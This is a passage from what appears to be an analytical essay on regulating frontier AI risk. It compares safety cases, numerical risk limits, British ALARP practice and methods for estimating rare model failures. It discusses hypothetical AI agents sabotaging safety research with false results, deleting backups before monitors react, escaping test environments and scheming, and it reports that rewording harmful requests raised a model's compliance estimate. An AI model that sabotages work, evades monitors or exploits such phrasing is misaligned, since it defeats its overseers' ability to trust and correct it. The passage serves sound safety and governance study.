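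*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI coding agent at a frontier developer. It finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise sound safeguard useless. Suppose an agent needs two minutes to delete the company's backups, a monitoring program flags the deletion after five minutes, and an engineer can shut the agent down one minute later. The monitor and the off switch could both work perfectly when tested separately, but the backups would still be gone. The analysis also finds that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent, for example, if human reviewers got into the habit of approving whatever the monitor had passed.

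Leveson's theory supports the demand for understanding, but it does not necessarily support using safety cases to meet that demand. Buhl and colleagues list her among the critics who think safety cases can give false assurance.

### What a probability rests on

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argues that even when an analyst has thought of the right accident, the probability assigned to it doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. In the toy reactor example, the probability of a basement flood was 1 in 1,000 power losses. One analyst might get that figure from records of 5,000 power losses at similar sites, five of which came with a flood, while another might get it by asking a colleague. Both would calculate the same risk of a meltdown.

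Aven's point is that every such probability depends on background knowledge. In symbols, the analyst is not reporting P(A), the probability of an accident A, but

P(A | K)

which means the probability of A given K, where K is everything the analyst knows or assumes. If K includes the false assumption that no one ever starts a pump without its valve, the probability will be wrong, and nothing about the number will give this away. Aven therefore wants analysts to judge the strength of K and report it next to the probability. They should say how reasonable the assumptions are, how much relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the process that leads to the accident.

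Giving a range instead of a single figure, as supporters of numerical targets could say careful analysts already do, still leaves the estimate dependent on K. An analyst who never thought of the flood will leave it out of both the pessimistic and the optimistic estimate. This may be a modest problem for a reactor with decades of records, but K is weak on all four counts for a new AI model, where experts disagree about the basic mechanisms. A regulator that compares only P with a limit would ignore K, the more informative half of the submission.

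### How to build a safety case

An operator that writes a safety case has to put K in writing, where other people can challenge it. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the operator must first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, some risks never get addressed, and if it is too large, the operator has to answer for things it can't control. On Piper Alpha, a boundary around the platform's legs would have left out the pipelines from neighbouring platforms, which supplied much of the fuel for the fire. The operator must also state the conditions under which the case holds, such as the worst storm the platform can withstand.

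The next step is to find the hazards. Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. It helps to include someone from the night shift, because the drawings show a safety valve in place and only the people on the platform know how often it is away in the workshop. The team logs each hazard and assigns someone to deal with it.

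The operator then chooses its controls. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, but a gas platform has to handle gas. Failing that, the operator can make the accident less likely, for example by having the maintenance crew padlock the pump's switch whenever they remove the valve. It can also make the accident less deadly by moving the living quarters further from the gas. Some risk will always remain, and Feakins and colleagues stress that a specific "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

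The operator then writes the argument. It might claim that nobody can start the pump while its safety valve is missing. The argument for this claim is that the crew member who removes the valve first locks the switch and keeps the only key, so even someone who doesn't know about the work can't start the pump. The evidence might be maintenance records and the results of surprise checks at night.

People writing a safety case can easily skip the argument and attach the evidence directly to the claim. Feakins and colleagues accuse Goemans and colleagues of doing this in their cyber template, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree to make such gaps visible. Goal Structuring Notation, the most common notation for this in high-risk industries, was used in the safety cases of three quarters of British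 military aircraft by 2014.

The regulator's job is to look for weaknesses in the operator's claim. The regulator might ask, for example, what happens when the crew member flies home with the key in his pocket. If the night shift keeps bolt cutters to remove the lock, the claim is false, and the operator has to change either the procedure or the claim.

After that, the operator has to keep the case up to date until it dismantles the platform, because a new compressor or a smaller crew can invalidate an argument that was sound last year. Operators can neglect this stage, and the length of the documents doesn't help. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, uses the term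 "paper safety" for documents that declare a system safe without making it so.

### A claim tree for an AI researcher

An argument about AI can have the same structure. Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to do some of its safety research. The hazard is that the agent sabotages the work by reporting false results, perhaps that a safeguard on the developer's next model works when it doesn't. The agent is too capable for humans to check all of its work efficiently.

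Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for an agent like this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). As a control, they propose training the agent through a game in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, and each earns rewards for exposing flaws in the other's answer. They hope this makes lying a losing strategy, because the opponent will point out the lie. The tree below uses their four main claims, with a top claim and examples of evidence added for illustration.

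- Top claim: using this agent for safety research will not lead the company to release a dangerous model.
  - Claim 1: the agent has become good at the debate game.
    - Evidence: its win rate against earlier versions of itself.
  - Claim 2: an agent that is good at the debate game is mostly honest. **(Thinnest evidence)**
    - Evidence: on questions with known answers, the honest side usually wins.
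  - Claim 3: the agent will not become much less honest once it starts work.
    - Evidence: results from continued debate training on samples of its real work.
  - Claim 4: the company can tolerate a few errors.
    - Evidence: records showing that someone else repeats every experiment on which a release depends.

The argument is that training makes the agent mostly honest (claims 1 and 2), further training keeps it that way (claim 3), and the company's procedures can handle the occasional false result (claim 4). The developer can test claim 1 directly. It can also do a lot to make claim 4 true through ordinary management, by repeating important experiments.

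Claim 2 has much weaker support. The developer can check whether the honest side wins only when it already knows the answer, but it wants the agent for questions that humans can't answer. On those questions, an agent might learn to win with arguments that sound convincing and that its opponent can't refute. Engels and colleagues ran oversight games and estimated that debate against a much stronger model would do barely better than guessing. An agent that is honest in debates might also lie at work if it can tell debates from work.

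Any engineer can inspect how a padlock stops a pump from starting, but nobody has a comparable account of why training a neural network to win debates should make it honest. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" states that its argument would become compelling only if researchers solved several open problems, and its tree of claims makes it fairly easy to see which of them to work on first.

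### Safe by design or safe by testing

Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in early 2024, several months before Buhl and colleagues did. Clymer's group described four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first three are that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent such harm, and that it behaves well. The fourth is for systems too advanced for humans to assess, where the developer could eventually rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has good reason to trust.

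Both papers recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only if AI developers copy those industries' methods as well as the name, and they think developers mostly haven't.

Critics' main complaint about AI safety cases is that they come too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing terrible and then argues that it is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment decisions. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, make hundreds of choices during development to keep an engine from hurting anyone, and the bird-strike tests at the end are one piece of evidence among many.

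An AI developer also makes choices that affect safety long before release. It can filter information about weapons out of the training data, or decide against a design that would hide the model's reasoning from human readers. If it learns at the end of a $2 billion training run that the model can explain how to make nerve agents, it must either pay to repeat much of the training or patch the model. A developer that starts its safety case on release day can only use it to defend the patch. Feakins and colleagues fear that such safety cases will provide safety only on paper. Like *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the safety practices emerging at frontier developers are often out of line with established risk management.

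The critique is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who note that some industries start their safety cases before development and that a case could inform the decision to begin a training run. Their sample case also expires, and the developer has to write a new one, once the model has improved by more than a year's expected progress in prompting and tools, or has had extra training that uses more than roughly a tenth of the original computation. Still, they treat release as the main example, and the later templates have done the same.

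The aircraft comparison also has a limit. Engineers can choose a safe alloy because they know how metal fatigues, but AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will change a model's behaviour until they train the model and test it. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Those rates come from tests, and if the true rate were 1 percent, the model would still scheme 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. Starting earlier would still leave developers dependent on testing, but it would oblige them to write down what they expected each decision to achieve, so that a reviewer could compare the expectation with the result.

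### Where an AI system ends

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the same York research community, doubts that the established methods work for advanced AI at all. He argues that anyone who tries to apply them faces the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field that looks for a general theory of what goals and agents are.

The first difficulty is deciding what to include in the system being analyzed, because users connect general-purpose models to their email, their bank accounts and other models. If the developer analyzes only the model, it leaves out the tools through which the model could do damage, while including everything the model can reach over the internet would mean analyzing a large share of the world's computers. Safety engineers usually keep their task manageable by considering only a system's intended use and the conditions it was designed for. But a general-purpose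 model has no short list of intended uses, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries. With so many possible settings, no list of hazards could be complete.

A developer can answer part of this by setting a boundary. It could confine a coding agent to one isolated network with no internet access, and write a case that covers only that use. Releasing the same agent to the public would need another case, and if the developer couldn't write one, the regulator would have learned something important. Unlike an oil platform, though, a capable agent might escape its boundary, so the developer would also need evidence that the boundary will hold. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments. It also criticises Britain for having neither risk thresholds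 for AI nor a requirement for safety evidence before release.

An incomplete list of hazards is at least as bad for a numerical target as for a safety case, as the forgotten flood in the toy reactor showed. A reviewer of a safety case can go through the list and ask what is missing. This makes the safety case the better choice, but it doesn't answer Long's objection, because both approaches could be inadequate for the most capable systems.

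### Writing to persuade

Another criticism, from Greenblatt (2025) in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, is that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will start to think like its defenders. He expects the problem to be worse at AI companies, because a company that couldn't write a good safety case very probably wouldn't stop but would write a bad one, under pressure to look as good as possible.

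Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Outside reviewers with no financial stake would see the unpublished material and say publicly whether the company had cut anything important. Haddon-Cave similarly proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", although Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

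Clymer is more optimistic about the effect on researchers. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking, and says the work has improved his own. He noticed, for instance, that a fault too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer that tests 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Across ten million daily conversations, users would encounter it about 100 times.

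The York reply to Greenblatt is that he has described a bad safety case. In established practice, developers collect evidence about risks throughout development, which is roughly what he is asking for. This fairly answers the charge that safety cases neglect evidence, but it does little about the motive of the case's author, who still works for a company that wants permission to release its model, even if the work starts two years earlier.

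Greenblatt also considers the good counterargument that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that when evidence is sparse, it matters a great deal whether the official conclusion is "the company can't show that this is safe" or "nobody has shown that this is dangerous". He agrees about the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. That prediction is reasonable where companies write safety cases voluntarily. It is much weaker where a regulator can refuse a licence, as Britain's nuclear regulator can, because the company then needs its approval.

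A regulator that insisted on demonstrated understanding would be asking for a lot. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* points out that an expert might reasonably think there is an 80 percent chance that a model isn't scheming, yet have no way to become confident of this even if it is true. A safety case that an auditor can check step by step is harder still. Greenblatt suggests that developers should probably attempt a safety case anyway, publish it in the risk report and let the outside reviewers critique it.

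## Numbers as one part of a safety argument

A regulator can ask for both a calculated risk and a reasoned argument, and use the number to decide how closely to examine the argument. Britain's nuclear regulators have done this since the late 1980s, and their experience shows how the approach works and how it can go wrong.

### Three regions of risk

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE, which regulated nuclear safety at the time, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE did so in 1988, and republished the document in 1992 after public comment. It sorts risks into three regions. These are the limits for a member of the public:

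| Annual risk of death | Region | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Demands urgent action and considers closing the plant |
| Between the two limits | Tolerable | Asks whether the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Checks that the claim is justified, then usually moves on |

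According to The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, HSE compared the upper limit with the average risk of dying in a traffic accident and asked new nuclear stations to meet 1 in 100,000. For risks above the upper limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical sites, calls for action "almost irrespective of cost".

Neither limit determines whether the operator has obeyed the law, because the legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. An operator whose plant has a risk of 1 in 2 million still breaks the law if it hasn't fitted a £500 valve that would halve the risk. If a plant is above the upper limit, its operator may already have done everything reasonably practicable. ONR gives the example of stores holding very hazardous material, where switching the plant off doesn't remove the material. The limits are a policy for directing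 inspectors' attention. To satisfy the law, the operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* treats these two questions as the core of the test.

### Moving the generator

The toy reactor with the shared basement shows how an operator might answer. Floods there cause a meltdown about once in 10,000 years. Suppose a meltdown would kill 200 people and cost £9.6 billion in evacuation, clean-up and lost farmland.

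British analysts value preventing one death at about £2 million, according to *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update* (Goodfellow, 2025). This is the total that many people would pay to each avoid a small risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

The 200 deaths therefore add £400 million, and the total harm is £10 billion. At a frequency of once in 10,000 years, that averages £1 million a year, or £30 million over the 30 years the plant has left. (A real analysis would give less weight to the later years.) Moving the generator uphill would cost £90 million, including the profit the operator would lose while the reactor is off.

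An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject spending £90 million to gain £30 million. British courts have tilted the scales towards safety since a 1949 coal-mining case, and an operator may refuse a measure only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk it removes. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, turns this into a formula. The operator may refuse if

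cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Here the left side is 3, so the decision depends on the factor. The operator must move the generator if the factor is 10 but can leave it in the basement if the factor is 2. No court has ever set a factor, and HSE has no formula for one. Its nuclear inspectors started from evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

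If a meltdown has a 2 percent chance of killing a given neighbour, that neighbour's risk is 0.00011 × 0.02, or about 2 in a million per year. This is just above the broadly acceptable region, so the factor should be close to 2 and the generator can stay.

Now suppose someone suggests a watertight door that costs £6 million and stops nine floods in ten. Its benefit is £27 million, so the operator has to install it. With the door in place, moving the generator would remove only the last tenth of the flood risk. That benefit is worth £3 million, and the move costs £90 million, or 30 times as much, so even a factor of 10 wouldn't require it. An operator that proposes a cheap fix first can make the better one look far too expensive, which is presumably one reason why ONR wants operators to begin with the safest option and explain why they can't do it.

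Whether moving the generator is worth the money also depends on the flood estimate. If a flood accompanied 1 in 300 power losses instead of 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be about £100 million, more than the move costs. HSE expects operators to vary their assumptions like this, particularly when they use the analysis to justify not taking a safety measure.

ONR regards the ALARP test as mainly qualitative, and won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument or as a reason to ignore established good practice. Reactor designers normally keep backup systems apart, so an inspector could demand separation, or something equally good, without first establishing how often the basement floods. ONR doesn't consider whether the operator can afford the measure. It might allow some leeway for an old plant, though, since it accepts that older facilities may meet the legal test at a higher risk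 than new ones.

### Repairs and refuges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives calculated risk a similar role when an operator wants to change a licensed plant. Suppose the operator wants permission to keep the plant running for two weeks, instead of three days, while its diesel generator is being repaired. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the operator calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of damage to the reactor core.

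- If the increase is below 1 in a million per year, the NRC regards it as very small and will normally consider the request.
- If it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.
- If it is any larger, the NRC will not normally consider it.

The operator must also meet four conditions that don't depend on the calculation. The change has to comply with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It has to preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause a disaster. It has to leave adequate safety margins, such as the gap between the pressure a pipe normally carries and the pressure that would burst it. The operator also has to monitor what happens after the change. The layers and margins offer some protection against hazards the analyst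 left out of the event tree, such as a flood. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed". In a "risk-based" approach, the decision would depend on the calculated number alone.

British offshore regulators use a number for one narrow part of the safety case. On Piper Alpha, smoke killed many of the men who were waiting in the living quarters for instructions. Operators must now provide a temporary refuge, where the crew can shelter from fire, smoke and gas while they work out what has happened and prepare to leave. The operator states how long the refuge will last, perhaps an hour, and calculates how often an accident would make it uninhabitable sooner than that. HSE's criterion is that this should happen no more than about once in 1,000 years, and an operator close to the limit has to argue convincingly that it can't do better. A platform exactly at the limit would have about a 2.5 percent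 chance of such a failure over 25 years.

The criterion covers a single barrier, with walls, doors and an air supply that engineers can test for heat and leaks. That makes the frequency easier to defend than a figure for everything that might kill someone on the platform. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often a monitoring program misses an attempt at sabotage, and accept qualitative arguments for the rest of the safety case.

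### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers use risk limits mostly to help choose capability thresholds. Developers would then make release decisions mainly by checking models against those thresholds.

In the earlier power grid example, 15 groups using the model each made 4 attempts per year, or 60 in total. Suppose the developer decides to accept one extra blackout every 20 years, which is 0.05 per year. There were already 0.02 per year without the model, so the total may rise to 0.07. Dividing by 60 attempts gives a success rate of about 1.17 in 1,000, a sixth higher than the 1 in 1,000 the attackers managed on their own. Experts then estimate which score on a set of hacking tests corresponds to that improvement, and this score becomes the capability threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

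This has a clear advantage over picking a score that sounds alarming. Koessler and colleagues object that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and ignore how likely that is, which can make the companies' thresholds needlessly strict.

The result is sensitive to the number of groups, however. If there are 12 instead of 15, the permitted success rate rises to about 1.5 in 1,000, nearly half above the original rate rather than a sixth above it. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about the number of attackers, and the conversion hides that disagreement by producing a test score that looks exact.

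For this reason, Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk limit to be the sole basis for setting a capability threshold or releasing a model. They would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as making sure that a system fails harmlessly. They would rely more on risk limits if risk estimates became more reliable. They allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate shows to be too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This exception seems too generous, because they describe AI risk estimates as "still highly unreliable", and a company could always cite that unreliability to justify keeping its threshold.

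### What 166 experts wanted

Other experts also prefer risk limits as advice rather than as rules. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 people in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Schuett was also one of Koessler's co-authors.

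| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Between the upper and lower limits, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
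| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

Respondents also strongly supported separate limits for separate harms, such as deaths and economic damage, so they seem to have rejected a single limit for everything rather than limits in general. That would explain the apparent contradiction between the first and last rows. The third row is the British ALARP test applied to AI, and it did fairly well.

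Respondents were lukewarm about quantitative or semi-quantitative thresholds (the latter being a range of values). On the statement that thresholds should take one of these forms, 32.2 percent were neutral, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. Respondents cared much more that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. That statement had the highest mean score in the survey, 1.56.

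Private-sector respondents were less supportive of Koessler's main recommendation, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Their average score was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the survey may have led people to accept them. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024.

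### How sure is the argument?

A decision-maker who relies mainly on the safety argument will want to know how much confidence to place in it. Some researchers have tried to express that confidence as a number too.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in software safety, include such a number in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases. They put the logic first. Reviewers search for anything that would overturn the argument, and keep going until they believe no credible objection remains. The authors also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite, so a test that a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one counts for nothing. Only after this do they estimate probabilities, and one cautious way to combine them is to add up the doubts:

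doubt about the conclusion ≤ sum of the doubts about each step

The safety case for an AI researcher trained through debate rested on four claims. If a reviewer has 5 percent doubt about each of three claims and 40 percent about the weak one, that an agent good at debating is mostly honest, the doubts add up to 55 percent. The reviewer is then guaranteed only 45 percent confidence that the whole argument holds. Even a stronger argument, with 20 steps and 1 percent doubt about each, guarantees only 80 percent confidence.

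The chance that the argument itself is wrong is a serious problem for any safety case that concludes with a tiny probability. Suppose a developer argues that the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, and a reviewer is 90 percent sure that the argument is right. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong.

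Nobody has shown that such confidence figures are trustworthy, though. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods for calculating them. They changed some details in the examples that the inventors had used to demonstrate their methods, and found that every method could produce implausible results. This might happen if a method averages confidence over 20 hazards, because the result will barely move when one of them, perhaps the flood, has no protection at all. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

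Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on frontier AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an argument that a model is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. They had language models act as a panel of experts who give estimates with reasons, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. This leaves a record that others can inspect and repeat. But similar models probably share blind spots, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues found that confidence was hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it improved the safety case. That improvement is a good reason to attempt the exercise, but it doesn't justify basing a release on the resulting number.

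### When advice becomes a target

In January 2025 the British government set up a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. The taskforce reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the regulator's advisory numbers were being treated as mandatory.

Its clearest example is ONR's lower target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give a member of the public. The target comes from the broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in a million per year. The standard model of radiation harm assumes a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, even at very low doses. Dividing one by the other gives

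0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts per year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. That is 135 times the annual allowance of 0.02 millisieverts. One transatlantic flight gives a passenger a dose equal to four years of the allowance.

Officially, inspectors use this target only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. But ONR also says the lower targets reflect "modern standards and expectations", and the taskforce found that both operators and inspectors treat them as goals. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* confirms that they were design objectives for the British version of the EPR reactor. Good performance by existing plants also raised expectations for new ones. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although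 its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

This happened without anyone turning the numbers into rules. Operators need the regulator's permission, and adding equipment is often easier than arguing. During the assessment of another reactor design, the designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Operators that argue sometimes win. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection on a new building.

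Numerical risk targets are not to blame for all of this, because good practice hardened into fixed rules in the same way. Some inspectors objected to a reactor's fuel pool because Sizewell B had a 30-centimetre limit on lifting, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One suggested alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The taskforce wants operators to do more calculations, since most ALARP arguments are qualitative and it thinks this leads to disproportionate decisions. Its remit was to modernise regulation for a government that wants more reactors, so it had some incentive to look for excessive caution, but the examples it found are fairly convincing.

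The taskforce's own remedy would make decisions depend more on the numbers. It proposed that ONR presume that any risk in the broadly acceptable region is ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. Operators would then win most of these cases because the risk is below the lower limit. The taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with one of plain proportionality, which would weaken the case for spending £90 million on a generator to gain £30 million.

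The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define gross disproportion in law and to convene an expert panel to clarify the three regions, while leaving the legal dose limits unchanged. It expected revised guidance from the regulators in December 2026. A separate panel under Lord Vallance oversees the reforms and meets quarterly, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* suggests that risks that would stop a licence application today may become acceptable.

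British operators treated advisory numbers as binding because someone else could refuse them permission. An AI developer that approves its own releases could easily face pressure to dismiss such numbers instead. If a risk estimate comes out too high a week before launch, the developer can decide that the estimate is unreliable. As a partial fix, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify a regulator with the power to veto the release. The developer could still dispute the estimate, but it would have to convince a regulator that doesn't profit from the launch.

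## Whether failure rates of frontier AI can be estimated

How reliably a failure rate can be estimated depends on the harm, so a developer that calls an unwelcome risk estimate unreliable will sometimes be right. Researchers can often predict within a factor of five how frequently a new chatbot will misbehave in everyday ways, but expert estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Most of the harms that worry regulators fall in between.

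### The rule of three

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. If a model fails 12 of 10,000 tests, its failure rate is probably close to 1.2 in 1,000. If it fails none, the count is much less informative, because a model that fails once in a million tests would almost certainly get the same result as one that never fails.

A clean record can still rule out high failure rates. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the worst system that would still have a 5 percent chance of passing them all, set

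(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

np ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this limit, an engineer would need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

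AI tests are much quicker, but AI models also get much more use. A model that passes 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of use.

### The limits of testing software

Two papers from 1993 explained why software engineers can't easily avoid this arithmetic. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked at alternatives to longer testing, such as having two teams write the same program separately so that one version still works if the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent takes about as much testing as directly measuring the rate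 at which both fail. Experiments had already found that separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes, so two versions can share a flaw, much as the toy reactor's two safeguards shared a basement.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, working in London, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

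t / (t + s)

A system that has worked for a year therefore has an even chance of working for another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten more. An engineer who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap as large as the one in aviation, where regulators don't ask for software failure rates.

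### Making rare failures common

These arguments mostly treat software as a black box. But AI researchers can inspect and change a model's internals, and several groups have used this to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by counting failures.

Their main technique, importance sampling, deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher alters a copy of the model so that it gives each of those dangerous answers 10,000 times as often, or once in 10 attempts overall. Out of 1,000 samples from the copy, about 100 will be dangerous. The researcher can calculate how likely each answer was under both models, so she counts each dangerous answer as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The total is about 0.01 failures in 1,000 samples, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's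 failure rate.

The correction works only for answers that the copy produces. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of dangerous answer 9 times in 100,000, and the copy almost never gives it. The researcher would probably still report 1 in 100,000, although the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three tiny language models. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular rare word next. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked words with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those rates.

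Some of the methods searched for inputs that make the model produce the word. Others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated. One of these split each recording into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The search methods were more accurate, but search can also fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input cryptographically. The probability of a given output is easy to work out, but nobody could find an input that produces it. A model with a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour might pose a similar problem.

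Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison and found that the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest words, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but it scored worse than recombination when they penalised underestimates heavily. A regulator would have to state in advance how heavily it penalises underestimates, because a developer that could choose a method after seeing the results would be tempted to pick one that gave zeros.

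Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied whole answers, which are closer than single words to the failures that regulators worry about. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small chat models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests. By steering a copy of each model towards harmful answers, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

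The researchers also found that an estimate for one question is little help in predicting the estimate for another. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of complying. Rewording the request to ask for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender" raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. The lower figure is too small to check by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones, so the true gap may be smaller, but a safety test that happened to use the first wording would be badly misleading. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

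In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by retraining the copy instead of steering it. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the smaller of their two models, 95 percent of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Once the copy was ready, each estimate used only 128 samples, far fewer than the rule of three would suggest are needed. However, the larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and each estimate applies to one fixed prompt. The researchers also had to define each event precisely enough for a computer to recognise it, which is easy for "the output contains this word" but hard for "the agent has begun to sabotage the project".

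### Extending the line

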